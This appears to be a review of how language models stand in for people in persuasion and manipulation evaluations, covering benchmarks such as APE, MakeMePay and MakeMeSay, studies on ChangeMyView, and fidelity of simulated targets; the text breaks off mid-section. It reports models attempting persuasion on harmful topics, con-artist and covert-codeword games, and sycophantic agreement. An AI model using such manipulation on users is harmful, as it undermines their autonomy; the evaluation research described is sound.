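# Simulated people in tests of persuasion and belief change: what LLM stand-ins can and cannot measure

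## What is measured, and where do simulated people come in?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change what people believe. In several experiments, they persuaded people as well as human persuaders did, or better. AI developers and regulators therefore want to know how persuasive a new model is, preferably before its release. The direct way to test this is to ask people what they think before and after they talk to the model. In many current tests, a second LLM takes the place of the person being persuaded, and sometimes a third grades the exchange. These tests follow the logic of the experiment with people, so this section describes that experiment first.

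### The experiment with people

A participant reads a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", and rates their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read a message or hold a conversation, and rate the same claim again. The *belief shift* is the second rating minus the first, so someone who goes from 40 to 52 has a belief shift of +12.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines *persuasion* as an intentional effort to influence another party's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication. The term covers rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and manipulation, which works covertly, for example through deception. A speaker's attempt at persuasion can fail to shift a listener's beliefs, and beliefs can also shift without such an attempt. For example, a chatbot that agrees with everything may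 harden an opinion without any effort to promote it. *Entrenchment* means that beliefs systematically move further in the direction they already lean, whatever the evidence.

A change in belief does not by itself show that the message had any effect. Suppose 200 people rate the claim that cities should close their centres to cars. A coin toss then decides whether each person reads an argument for the claim or an equally long text about gardening.

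| Group | Average before | Average after | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for closing centres to cars | 40 | 49 | +9 |
| Text about gardening | 40 | 46 | +6 |

The people who read the argument moved by 9 points, but the gardening group moved by 6 without reading it, so the argument accounts for 3. The other 6 could have many causes. Some people think the matter over once a questionnaire raises it, some guess what the researcher hopes to see, and some gave a careless first answer. Without the gardening group, a researcher would report an effect of 9 points instead of 3. Assigning people by coin toss also matters, because only chance and the text can then explain a difference between the groups.

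Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, ran a version of this with conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5 argued with each participant, always against the side the participant initially favoured. In the control dialogues, participants rated one claim and talked about another. For example, someone might rate the claim about social media while discussing whether dogs are better than cats. Participants moved towards the model's side significantly more than in the control dialogues, in text and in audio, and on personal decisions as well as public issues. The control group looks very small, though, because the three persuasion groups account for 162 of the 171 conversations in this comparison. Moore and colleagues also asked participants to rate their belief after every message from the model. About half of the people they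 traced hardly moved, and the rest moved a good deal early on and then drifted part of the way back. The average change from before to after the conversation would not show either pattern.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest human experiment of this kind considered here, which is about everyday advice. It randomly assigned 1,035 people to six conditions. Each participant picked a practical question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For investing, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Participants then had a conversation of five to ten exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-4o, rated the statement again, and learned what the study had been about. The model had a hidden aim in four of the conditions, harmful in two and benign in two, and it had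 a profile of the participant in three of the six.

### Language models as simulated targets

Language models can take over three jobs in such an experiment. A *simulated target* plays the person whose belief the persuader tries to change, and the experiment measures that belief. A *simulated user* writes the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant, whether or not anyone measures its beliefs. An *LLM judge* replaces a human rater and either grades a text or conversation or predicts how far a reader's belief moved. A model playing a target or user usually gets a *persona*, a description of the person to play, which can range from a single line about an opinion to a full life story.

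In 2025, Ahnert and colleagues devised a test in which a persuader tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted it to run on fifteen different persuaders. The model playing the target receives one of two personas, easy or hard to persuade, and one of two settings, a canteen lunch or a social media thread. The persuader then has five rounds to change the target's mind. Outside the conversation, the target answers a three-item questionnaire about its intentions, on seven-point scales, after the first round and again after the last. The score is the difference between the two measurements. Because the first measurement comes after the first persuasive message, the score leaves out any effect of that message.

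How the persuaders ranked depended heavily on the choice of persona. Dementaviciute and colleagues ranked the fifteen persuaders by their success with the easy persona, then again by their success with the hard one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was −0.30, so a persuader that did well with one persona tended, if anything, to do worse with the other.

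Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, built a more general procedure and applied it to 961 contestable claims and 817 false answers to factual questions. It runs as follows:

1. The target model reads a claim, states its opinion and gives a score from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support).
2. The persuader model argues for the claim, whatever its own opinion of it.
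3. The target replies and gives a new score. In the longer version the persuader gets up to four messages, and the exchange stops early if the score reaches 5.
4. A separate prompt then asks the target for its final opinion and a last score.

The researchers divide the change in score by the largest change possible in that direction. If the score rises from s₀ to s₁, the result is (s₁ − s₀) / (5 − s₀), and if it falls, the result is (s₁ − s₀) / (s₀ − 1). A target that goes from 2 to 4 therefore counts as +0.67, and one that goes from 2 to 1 counts as −1. Because a one-point drop can outweigh a two-point rise, an average near zero doesn't necessarily mean that the raw rises and falls cancel out.

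This procedure has no equivalent of the gardening text, but Bozdag and colleagues did repeat the opening question to the target models five times. For four of the five models, the opening score differed from the average of the repeated answers by 0.3 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale. For the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, it differed by more than a full point. The team considers the other four stable enough, which seems fair for comparing persuaders, since every persuader faces the same recorded opening. It is less reassuring for measuring the size of a shift, because part of the shift may come from asking again.

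Measured agreement also depends on when the target is asked. On false claims, agreement rose during the conversation and dropped at the final question. According to Bozdag and colleagues, some persuaders had come round to the target's view, so the target was agreeing with a partner who no longer defended the claim. When the final prompt repeated the claim, the target no longer agreed.

Researchers can also measure a model's belief from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, rather than from a written score. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) uses a question with seven answers, ordered along a scale, and records the probability the model assigns to each. The belief is the probability-weighted average of the answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the model splits its probability evenly between the fifth and sixth answers, the belief is 0.75, whereas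 a single written answer would hide the split. Roy's master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), compares the whole distribution before and after the argument using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between distributions. This shows the size of a change but not its direction, so a sceptic whom the argument repels can score as high as one whom it persuades.

OpenAI's two persuasion games measure behaviour instead of asking about belief. In MakeMePay, the persuader plays a con artist and the target has 100 dollars. In the 2026 adaptation by Dementaviciute and colleagues, they talk for up to ten turns, and the target can hand over money by writing a payment tag. There, the score is the average amount handed over across 250 games. In MakeMeSay, the persuader knows a secret codeword and tries to get the target to say it. After 15 rounds, the target has to guess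 the word, and a judge model decides whether the target noticed it. The persuader wins only if the target said the word first and failed to identify it.

### Language models as simulated users

The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), from *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful. A model also plays that person, but nobody scores what it believes. The eval uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories, which range from harmless facts to incitement to mass murder.

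The model under test is instructed to convince the user of one statement. GPT-4o is instructed to play a human who firmly disagrees, with a belief in the statement set at random between 0 and 20 out of 100. This simulated user opens by stating its disagreement, and the two talk for three rounds. After each reply from the tested model, an evaluator model, also GPT-4o, reads the conversation and labels the reply as an attempt to persuade or no attempt. Another model identifies refusals. The software can also prompt the simulated user to report its belief during the conversation, which would make it a simulated target, but Kowal and colleagues left that option off for all their reported results.

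FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the test, explains in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that the method looks at what the tested model writes, so it does not depend on the model's ability to change a simulated mind. That is mostly right, but the stand-in still has some influence on what the tested model writes. When Kowal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the simulated user and kept everything else the same, the tested model's rate of persuasion attempts on the most harmful topics in the first round rose from 64% to 71%, and its refusals fell from 28% to 19%.

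### Language models as judges

In some tests, a reader who took no part in the conversation rates the persuader. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model that is told to act as an impartial expert. The judge receives the persuasion task, the background of both parties and the full conversation. It must first check that the persuader stuck to the task, then rate effectiveness from 1 to 5 and justify the rating. A rating of 3, for example, means that the persuader offers reasoned arguments, responds to concerns and shows flexibility.

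That describes good arguing, which is separate from whether the other party gave in. In the version they ran, Dementaviciute and colleagues recorded whether the simulated target accepted or rejected the request, but did not count that decision in the score. The score therefore doesn't measure belief change, though it is fine for some purposes, and a human debating coach might grade in the same way.

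Shen and colleagues give their judge models a harder task, which is to read a real conversation between a participant and GPT-4o and predict how far the participant's rating moved. The researchers can check each prediction against the participant's real rating. The correlation was moderate, roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and some models systematically predicted too much or too little movement.

### A model's own persuadability

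The target in *Persuade Me if You Can* has no persona. The prompt calls it "a sensible AI agent", and its opening score is the model's own answer. The result that GPT-4o resists false claims much more strongly than Llama-3.3-70B is therefore about GPT-4o itself. Such results are useful because a customer may try to talk a bank's chatbot out of its safeguards, or one AI agent may feed another a false claim. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) considers models used as legal decision tools, where it matters whether a clever argument can sway them. These are all questions about the models themselves, so they need no comparison with humans.

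Roy's thesis uses almost the same set-up for the other purpose. Persona-prompted models stand in for human sceptics because Roy lacked the time and resources to use real ones. Roy assumes that models trained on human writing approximate the distribution of human beliefs. Any conclusion about people depends on this assumption, which could hold for some beliefs and fail for others, and we couldn't tell which from the simulated conversations alone.

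A study can easily slide from one purpose to the other. Bozdag and colleagues study the models themselves, but they also offer their procedure as a scalable alternative to human assessment. They point out that it ranks three Claude models in the same order of persuasiveness as an earlier study with human readers. This is encouraging, as they say, but it is weak evidence, because three items would fall into a given order by chance one time in six.

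### The tests developers use

OpenAI reported MakeMePay and MakeMeSay in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for its o1 model in December 2024. The same card includes ChangeMyView, a test named after a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters compare the arguments in this test, so it needs no simulated target. Anthropic's 2024 study comes closest to the classic experiment, because human readers reported how much they agreed with a claim before and after reading a model's argument.

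Since then manipulation has become a regular item in safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assess, and Google DeepMind's safety framework also includes it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on harmful manipulation alongside sections on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers outside the companies still run the older tests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) repeated APE on newer models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models now almost never complied on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

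The tests agree only weakly on how to rank models. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published methods, including the two OpenAI games, to use the same simulated target and the same judge, and ran them on the same fifteen models. Seven models came first on at least one method. Across the eight methods that gave reliable scores, the average rank correlation between methods was 0.25, and among the five most advanced models it was zero.

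Refusals explain part of this. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 declined every game of MakeMeSay and so scored nothing, although it was among the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion. On a test that asks for arguments in favour of a false claim, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its texts. When it did argue as asked, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all models. A low score can therefore mean that a model can't manipulate or that it refuses to, and the difference matters when deciding whether to release it. Excluding refusals raises the average agreement only to 0.34. Every method used the same target, GPT-4.1-mini, so the study doesn't show how the models would have ranked with real people as targets.

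### Why use stand-ins at all?

The reasons researchers mention most often for using simulated people are cost and speed. The comparison of nine methods took about 2,500 scored outputs per model, or about 37,000 in total. Shen and colleagues needed 1,035 volunteers to study one model in six conditions. A run of APE over a commercial interface takes around ten minutes, so a developer could repeat it for every intermediate version of a model in training. No laboratory can recruit people that quickly, and a human study that appears after the model's successor has come out is of limited use for release decisions.

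Repeatability is, to my-eye-level common sense, at least as strong a reason.

Researchers can routinely test fifteen different persuaders on the same simulated person, starting from the same state each time. They can't do this with a human participant, who can't return to the state of mind they were in before hearing an argument. Bozdag and colleagues give every persuader a target with the same opening statement and the same opening score, so differences in outcome can't be due to who signed up. Other researchers can rerun the same test years later, as long as the target model remains available.

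The ethical reason for using simulated people is the hardest to argue against. Using human participants to measure how well a model recruits for a terrorist group means exposing them to a capable recruiter, and debriefing them afterwards may not undo the damage. Kowal and colleagues cite the undisclosed persuasion study on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, which raised severe ethical concerns even though it avoided such dangerous topics. To find out what a model can do, regardless of what it is willing to do, developers have to test it before its final safety training, when exposing volunteers to it is least desirable. For the gravest kinds of manipulation, a simulated test may be the only option. An earlier review, *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* (2026) by Dementaviciute and co-authors, found 30 fully automated methods in 27 papers, and the advantages of simulation largely explain that number.

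None of this shows that the stand-ins behave like people. Kowal and colleagues call the assumption that language models adequately model human cognition "widely disputed". If the stand-ins don't behave like people, a fast and harmless test still measures the wrong thing, so it helps to define exactly what "behaving like people" would mean.

### Level fidelity and effect fidelity

A simulator has *level fidelity* if it shows a behaviour as often as people do, or to the same degree. It has *effect fidelity* if its behaviour changes as much as people's does when the message or the assistant's conduct changes. A simulator can have one and entirely lack the other. In an invented example, a developer compares how often users push back against two assistants, one careful and one that often gets things wrong.

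| Share of turns with pushback | Careful assistant | Careless assistant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Simulator A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Simulator B | 40% | 60% | 50% |

Simulator A pushes back in 20% of turns whatever the assistant says. Its rate matches the human average, so the simulator would pass a check of the average alone, but it is useless for comparing the assistants because it makes them look equally good. Simulator B pushes back 30 percentage points too often on average, but it correctly identifies the worse assistant and the size of the difference.

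The same holds for beliefs. In the car-free city centres example, people moved by 6 points without the argument and by 9 with it. A simulated target that moves by 16 points without the argument and by 19 with it is far too easily moved, but the difference still gives the argument's correct effect of 3 points. A target that moves by 7.5 points in both groups matches the human average across the groups but shows no effect of the argument.

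The kind of fidelity a test needs depends on the question. A developer comparing two models to see which is more manipulative can tolerate wrong levels if the simulated people respond to the difference between the models as real people would. Estimating how many users a model would persuade of a false belief requires accurate levels as well. Level fidelity is easier to check because one set of human conversations is enough to calculate the average, while effect fidelity requires human data from at least two conditions.

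## Are simulated people convinced by the same messages as real people?

To check effect fidelity, researchers can give a person and a model the same text and see whether both change their stated views. Most of the studies in this section use fixed texts, which suit this purpose because every reader gets the same message, whereas two conversations soon diverge. Models are poor at predicting how a particular person will react to a particular message, but noticeably better at predicting the average reaction of many people.

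### Arguments that changed someone's mind on Reddit

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post a view for others to challenge. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with the Greek letter delta. The deltas record which arguments worked on real people outside a laboratory. Tan, Niculae and colleagues compiled a large collection of these threads for *Winning Arguments* (2016). Chen, Chen and Li used that collection to test eight language models for *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026).

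Chen and colleagues kept only the deltas that a poster gave directly to a first reply, so that each change of view could be credited to one text rather than a long exchange. This left 2,262 posts. For each successful reply, they drew an unsuccessful one at random from the same thread, which gave 3,016 matched pairs. Each model saw a post with one reply at a time, along with a prompt telling it that it had written the post. It then answered whether the reply had changed its view. It had no persona apart from the post.

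The researchers measured agreement between model and poster with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which the model and the poster agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Because exactly half the replies had won a delta, chance agreement is easy to work out. A model that answers "yes" to a share q of the replies, without regard to their content, agrees with the poster on ½q + ½(1 − q) of them, which is always ½. If the model's error rate is e, then pₒ is 1 − e, and the formula becomes

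κ = (1 − e − ½) / ½ = 1 − 2e

A coin toss would get 50% of the replies wrong. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, got 41.1% wrong, so its kappa was 1 − 0.411/0.5 = 0.178. GPT-4o-mini, the worst, got 46.1% wrong and had a kappa of 0.079.

With balanced pairs, kappa also equals the rate at which the model accepts replies that convinced the poster minus the rate at which it accepts replies that didn't. The figures below come from the error rates of three of the models.

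| Model | Yields to replies that won a delta | Yields to replies that won none | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 0.11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 0.09 |

Chen and colleagues call GLM-4.7 *resistant* because in most of its errors the simulated poster stays unconvinced by a reply that persuaded the real one. They call Gemini *receptive* because most of its errors are the reverse. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B are also resistant, while GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B are receptive. MiniMax errs about equally in both directions, but it was much less consistent than the other models, giving the same answer in three repeated runs for only 58.5% of the replies.

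Gemini, playing a simulated person, yields more than twice as often as GLM-4.7, but neither model yields much more often to replies that persuaded real people than to replies that failed. A developer who switched the simulated target from GLM-4.7 to Gemini could therefore report that a chatbot had become far more persuasive when it hadn't changed.

### What people and models find convincing

Chen and colleagues then looked for features of the texts associated with persuasion. They fitted one logistic regression to the posters' deltas and another to the pooled answers of the eight models. An odds ratio above 1 means persuasion is more likely when the feature is stronger, and a ratio below 1 means it is less likely.

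| Feature | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply contains links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Reply uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reply says "we" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Post says "I" and "my" | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.16 |

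People and models agree on length, the strongest cue, and on links, but differ on novelty. Replies that used words the poster had not used were more likely to win a delta but less likely to convince a model. Tan and colleagues had already found the human result in the same forum by comparing successful replies with failed ones on closely related points, so that result doesn't depend on how Chen and colleagues chose their pairs.

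Some of the other contrasts are less certain. The odds ratios for formatting such as bullet points are almost the same (1.06 for posters and 1.05 for models), although Chen and colleagues describe models as more responsive to it. The effect is statistically significant only for the models, whose regression includes eight times as many answers. The researchers also used GPT-5.1 to label the replies by rhetorical strategy. The largest gap between people and models was for purely emotional appeals, which convinced 42% of the posters who received them and 24% of the models on average, but these replies make up only 1% of the sample, or about 60 texts. Appeals to credibility, such as expertise or personal experience, tended to work better on models than on people when combined with other strategies. Whether the post was about a fact, a value or a policy made no difference.

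### Playing the poster or observing the poster

A second version of the test kept nearly all the wording but described the model as an impartial observer and asked whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight models predicted persuasion less often than before, and all became resistant. Gemini changed most. It was persuaded by about 80% of replies when playing the poster, but as an observer it expected only about 20% to persuade the poster. Its error rate rose only slightly, from 45.6% to 46.8%.

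Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is talking to them. A model that plays the poster receives the argument as if it came from a user, so it tends to agree. A model that plays an observer isn't being addressed, so this tendency doesn't affect its answer. The explanation seems plausible, although the experiment doesn't isolate sycophancy as the cause. People usually make the opposite error and think that persuasive messages affect others more than themselves.

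The observer prompt also brought most of the models' cues closer to those of the posters. In particular, it weakened the models' excessive resistance when the original post was long. But it strengthened their reliance on "I" and "my" in the post and increased the mismatch over reply length. Simulated targets normally speak in the first person, while judges that predict belief shift from transcripts use the third person. This difference alone could make two tests give different results for the same message.

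### How much does a missing delta prove?

A poster who gives no delta may still have changed their view somewhat. *Change My View?* (Freeborn and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts deltas in the same forum, says that the delta almost certainly understates smaller shifts in belief. The first reply may also have begun a change of mind that came later in the exchange, but it still counts as a failure.

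The poster may often not have read the reply. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) counts 3.69 million comments on the forum's social and political posts. Of these, 38,165 received a delta, and the poster answered another 504,550. About 86% of the comments without a delta therefore got no response from the poster. Many of them were addressed to other commenters, so the share is probably lower among first replies. Tan and colleagues tried to make sure that the poster had seen enough failed arguments by requiring at least three before the poster's last comment in the thread, while Chen and colleagues drew their failed arguments at random.

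Noise in the labels makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, but it can't be the main reason their kappas are so low. Suppose that a third of the replies without a delta would have convinced a poster who read them carefully. A perfect stand-in, which reacts exactly as the poster would on reading each reply, would accept all of the successful replies and a third of the rest, for a kappa of 0.67. For the kappa to fall to 0.178, 82% of the replies without a delta would have to be convincing, which is hard to believe on a forum where about one comment in a hundred earns a delta.

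The design distorts the labels "resistant" and "receptive" more. Half of the replies in the sample were successful, but the prompts don't include this fact. A model that predicts most arguments will fail therefore looks resistant in this sample, even though its predictions would nearly always be right on the real forum.

A more serious objection is that no simulator could be a perfect stand-in. A poster's reaction to an argument depends on their experiences, mood and stubbornness, and a single post reveals little of that. To judge a kappa of 0.178 fairly, we would need to know how well another person predicts the reaction from the same post and reply, which Chen and colleagues don't report. The nearest evidence comes from *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), which used online debates with data on votes and voters' traits. In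 one task, language models did about as well as people at judging how much an argument would appeal to a particular individual, and combining the predictions of several models did better than people. If the same held on ChangeMyView, the low kappas would mostly show how hard it is to predict a stranger's reaction.

The models agreed with each other more than with the posters, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.55. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that language models share a way of judging. We would also expect this if the models picked up everything the text reveals and the posters' judgments also depended on private reasons. The reversed effect of novelty is better evidence of a real difference, because it is a tendency across thousands of replies, where private reasons should largely cancel out. If posters left some replies unread, that would weaken the tendency among them but would not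 normally reverse it.

### Real people and their simulated counterparts

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems, because every participant reads the message and states a belief before and after. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recruited 430 people in the UK, of whom 391 completed the survey on time. These participants rated three statements, one each about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. For each topic, they then read three comments from ChangeMyView, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they found them. This produced 1,173 pairs of ratings.

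Six models then simulated every participant individually. Each prompt included the participant's personal details (such as age, gender and occupation), short personality test results, familiarity with the topic and actual first rating, along with the same three comments. The average final rating differed significantly from the human average for only one of the six models, Llama-3.3-70B.

This is a fairly easy test to pass, because each set of comments contained arguments for both sides or was roughly neutral, so there was no strong overall push for a simulator to reproduce. When Pohl and colleagues split the results by topic and by set of comments, they found differences between people and models that cancelled out in the total. Errors for individual participants also cancel out in the average. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference, at 0.01 points, yet it missed the typical participant's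 final rating by 0.82 points. Gemini-3-Flash came closest to individual participants' ratings, with a typical miss of 0.64 points.

The models' ratings also changed differently from people's. People often kept their first rating, but when they changed it, they tended to move further than the models did. The models made small changes more often and mostly avoided the ends of the scale. A simulated population like this has too few people who ignore a message and too few who are converted by it, even if its average is right.

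Some models showed a framing effect that real people didn't. Half of the participants saw the statement that everyone should receive a universal basic income, and half saw the opposite claim. Real people's support fell by similar amounts in both groups after the comments, by 0.43 and 0.36 points. Simulated people run on Gemini-3-Flash lowered their support by 0.54 points if they saw the favourable statement, but by only about 0.05 if they saw the opposing one.

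The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were were unrelated to those of the people they simulated. The average rank correlation was between −0.04 and 0.02 for every model. But the participants also disagreed strongly with one another, and some ranked a comment first that others ranked last, so another participant chosen at random might not have predicted a person's ranking much better. The models, however, ranked the comments in much the same order whichever person they were simulating.

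When Pohl and colleagues withheld participants' real first ratings, the models had to guess each person's opening opinion from the personal details and then update it. All six models guessed too few strong opinions, and their final ratings all differed significantly from the human ones. By contrast, removing the demographic and personality details had no consistent effect in the three models tested. This is a problem for many persuasion tests, which give the simulated target a description and an invented opinion but not a real person's starting belief.

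Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, had the same difficulty when they repeated an experiment on belief networks with simulated people. The original participants rated a true or false statement about immigration or about oil and fuel from 0 to 4. They then saw other participants' ratings and reasons, could revise their own rating, and chose whose opinions to see in later rounds. Proma and colleagues used 12 openly available models to simulate 341 of these participants over three rounds each, which gave 1,023 cases. Each simulated participant received the demographic details and personality scores of a real one.

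For ten of the twelve models, the distribution of opening ratings already differed significantly from the human one. The highest correlation between a model's opening ratings and those of the individuals it simulated was 0.31. Models that reason at length before answering rated the statements too low on average, possibly because they detected the false ones, which made up two thirds of the set. A participant who believed a false statement therefore often had a simulated counterpart that gave it a low rating.

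After seeing other people's opinions, the models changed their ratings more than the human participants did. Proma and colleagues also measured conformity, as the correlation between how far a participant started from the others' average opinion and how far the participant then moved. This correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight. The models' changes only weakly matched those of the individual people they simulated. Part of that mismatch is inevitable because each model started from its own rating instead of the real participant's. A person who starts at 4 and a stand-in that starts at 1 should react differently to a group that averages 2.

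The models matched real participants better when choosing whom to follow. The average opinion of the people they picked correlated highly with the average opinion of those the real participants picked, though some of this similarity may be because both chose from the same list of candidates. Compared with real participants, most models chose people whose opinions were further from their own, so they showed a weaker preference for like-minded people.

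### The evidence for predicting average effects

Earlier results were more encouraging. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin and colleagues (2023) tested the illusory-truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer after seeing it before. Among both 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants, prior exposure raised ratings of how true a statement was, but not how interesting or important it was. In a companion study on populist framing, they compared simulated readers of news stories with an existing experiment on more than 7,000 people in 15 countries. The simulation reproduced several average effects, including the unexpected finding that anti-immigrant framing made a story less persuasive. However, it did not reproduce the finding that the effect of populist framing depended on how deprived readers felt compared with others.

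The best-known result on averages comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), in which Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants of 70 US survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. In 2025, Cui and colleagues replicated a large set of psychology and management experiments with language models. According to Pohl and colleagues, the models reproduced the main effects and the interactions between them, but the effects were consistently larger than in people. These experiments cover much more than persuasion, so they are only indirect evidence that models can predict the effects of messages.

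A high correlation with average effects is compatible with failure on individuals. Suppose that the messages in a study differ in how far they move the average reader, with a standard deviation of 2 points on the 0 to 100 scale. Individual readers of the same message differ much more, with a standard deviation of 15 points around its average. Now take a simulator that knows every message's true average effect and nothing at all about the readers. Its predictions correlate with the shifts of individual readers at only

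2 / √(2² + 15²) ≈ 0.13

If 500 people read each message, most of the individual variation averages out. The random error in each measured average is 15 / √500, or about 0.67 points, and the same predictions now correlate with the measured averages at

2 / √(2² + 0.67²) ≈ 0.95

The same simulator looks nearly useless in the first calculation and excellent in the second because the question has changed.

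The ChangeMyView comparison is the harder test because a single poster decides whether a reply succeeds. The data therefore can't show what proportion of people the same reply would have convinced, and a model could predict that proportion well and still get a low kappa. A correlation of 0.85 on averages, in turn, doesn't justify treating a simulated person as a copy of the person in its description. It also doesn't show that simulated people change their views by the right amount, because doubling every predicted effect would leave the correlation unchanged.

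Models may also do better on these tests because their training data included the published experiments or old Reddit threads, sometimes along with people's reactions. Hewitt and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high for unpublished experiments, which is evidence against memorization as the main explanation for their results. Pohl and colleagues say they can't rule out memorization for the models that matched their participants. The low agreement on ChangeMyView would be more striking if the models had seen those threads in training.

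### Choosing a campaign with simulated people

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, used simulation to choose messages before trying them on people. They tested seven ways of promoting environmentally friendly behaviour on 15,000 synthetic people with invented profiles and kept the four that seemed to work best: appeals to the reader's future self, moral appeals, concrete instructions and a "freestyle" version in which the model chose its own approach.

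The main experiment then compared real Americans, simulated participants with the traits of those same Americans, and fully synthetic people. The abstract gives a total of 3,200 participants, but three planned groups of 1,200 make 3,600. The analysis covers 3,458 (1,129 real, 1,129 simulated and 1,200 synthetic). Each participant either read a fixed text or talked to one of two chatbots for five rounds, so only a third of the design tests fixed messages.

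Real people's scores on a scale of sustainable consumption hardly changed, rising by 1.7% of the scale's range, compared with 13.9% for their simulated counterparts and 24.6% for the synthetic people. On a 0 to 100 scale of belief in climate change, after adjustment for starting belief, the simulated participants ended about 7.5 points higher than the real ones, and the synthetic participants about 11 points higher. Giving a model a real person's traits evidently helped, but the simulated participants were still far too easy to persuade. *Green Bots versus Red Bots* (Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues, 2026), which tested how rhetorical strategy affects persuasion, also found exaggerated belief shifts in 1,080 simulated dialogues.

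One question in the environmental study asked how much single-use plastic people already used. A short session about the climate can't change that, and the real participants' answers stayed the same. But the simulated participants' answers changed by about a fifth of the scale, and the synthetic participants' by about a sixth. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the models gave the socially desirable answer. At least some of the apparent persuasion was therefore a change that an argument could not have produced in a real person. We can't tell how much of the rest was a response to the arguments, because even the control group read a persuasive text and no group read something unrelated.

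The four finalist strategies also produced few significant effects among real people, and those were small. For some outcomes, the order of the strategies among synthetic people was nearly the reverse of their order among real people, with correlations around −0.9. Those correlations are unreliable because they are based on only four strategies, which differed so little in their effect on real people that there was hardly a true order to predict. Such small differences are probably common in persuasion testing. A simulator that can tell a strong treatment from a useless one across dozens of varied experiments may still be unable to pick the best of several competent messages whose real effects are within a point of each other.

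## Do simulated users respond to being contradicted as real users do?

Unlike a fixed text, an assistant can reply to the user, and when it disagrees, the rest of the conversation often depends on how the user reacts. Some people drop the point, some argue, and others end the conversation. A test with a simulated user relies on a language model to make these choices as people would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, comparing simulated replies with those that real people sent at the same point in the same conversation.

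### The stance gap

Huang took cases from April 2023 to July 2025 from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In each case, the user states a position as their own and the assistant responds to it. The response is a *challenge* if the assistant disagrees and an *endorsement* if it explicitly agrees. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the final classification without seeing the user's next message. The main sample contains 855 challenges and 922 endorsements.

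The simulator received the conversation up to that point and either wrote the user's next message or declined to reply. The main simulator was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, labelled every real and simulated message without being told which were real. A message counts as *pushback* if the user doubts, disputes or rejects what the assistant said, or insists on their own position.

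Real people who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both. Huang's *stance gap*, D, is the simulator's change in pushback minus the change in people:

D = (simulated rate after challenges − simulated rate after endorsements) − (real rate after challenges − real rate after endorsements)

D = (0.271 − 0.271) − (0.205 − 0.082) ≈ −0.12

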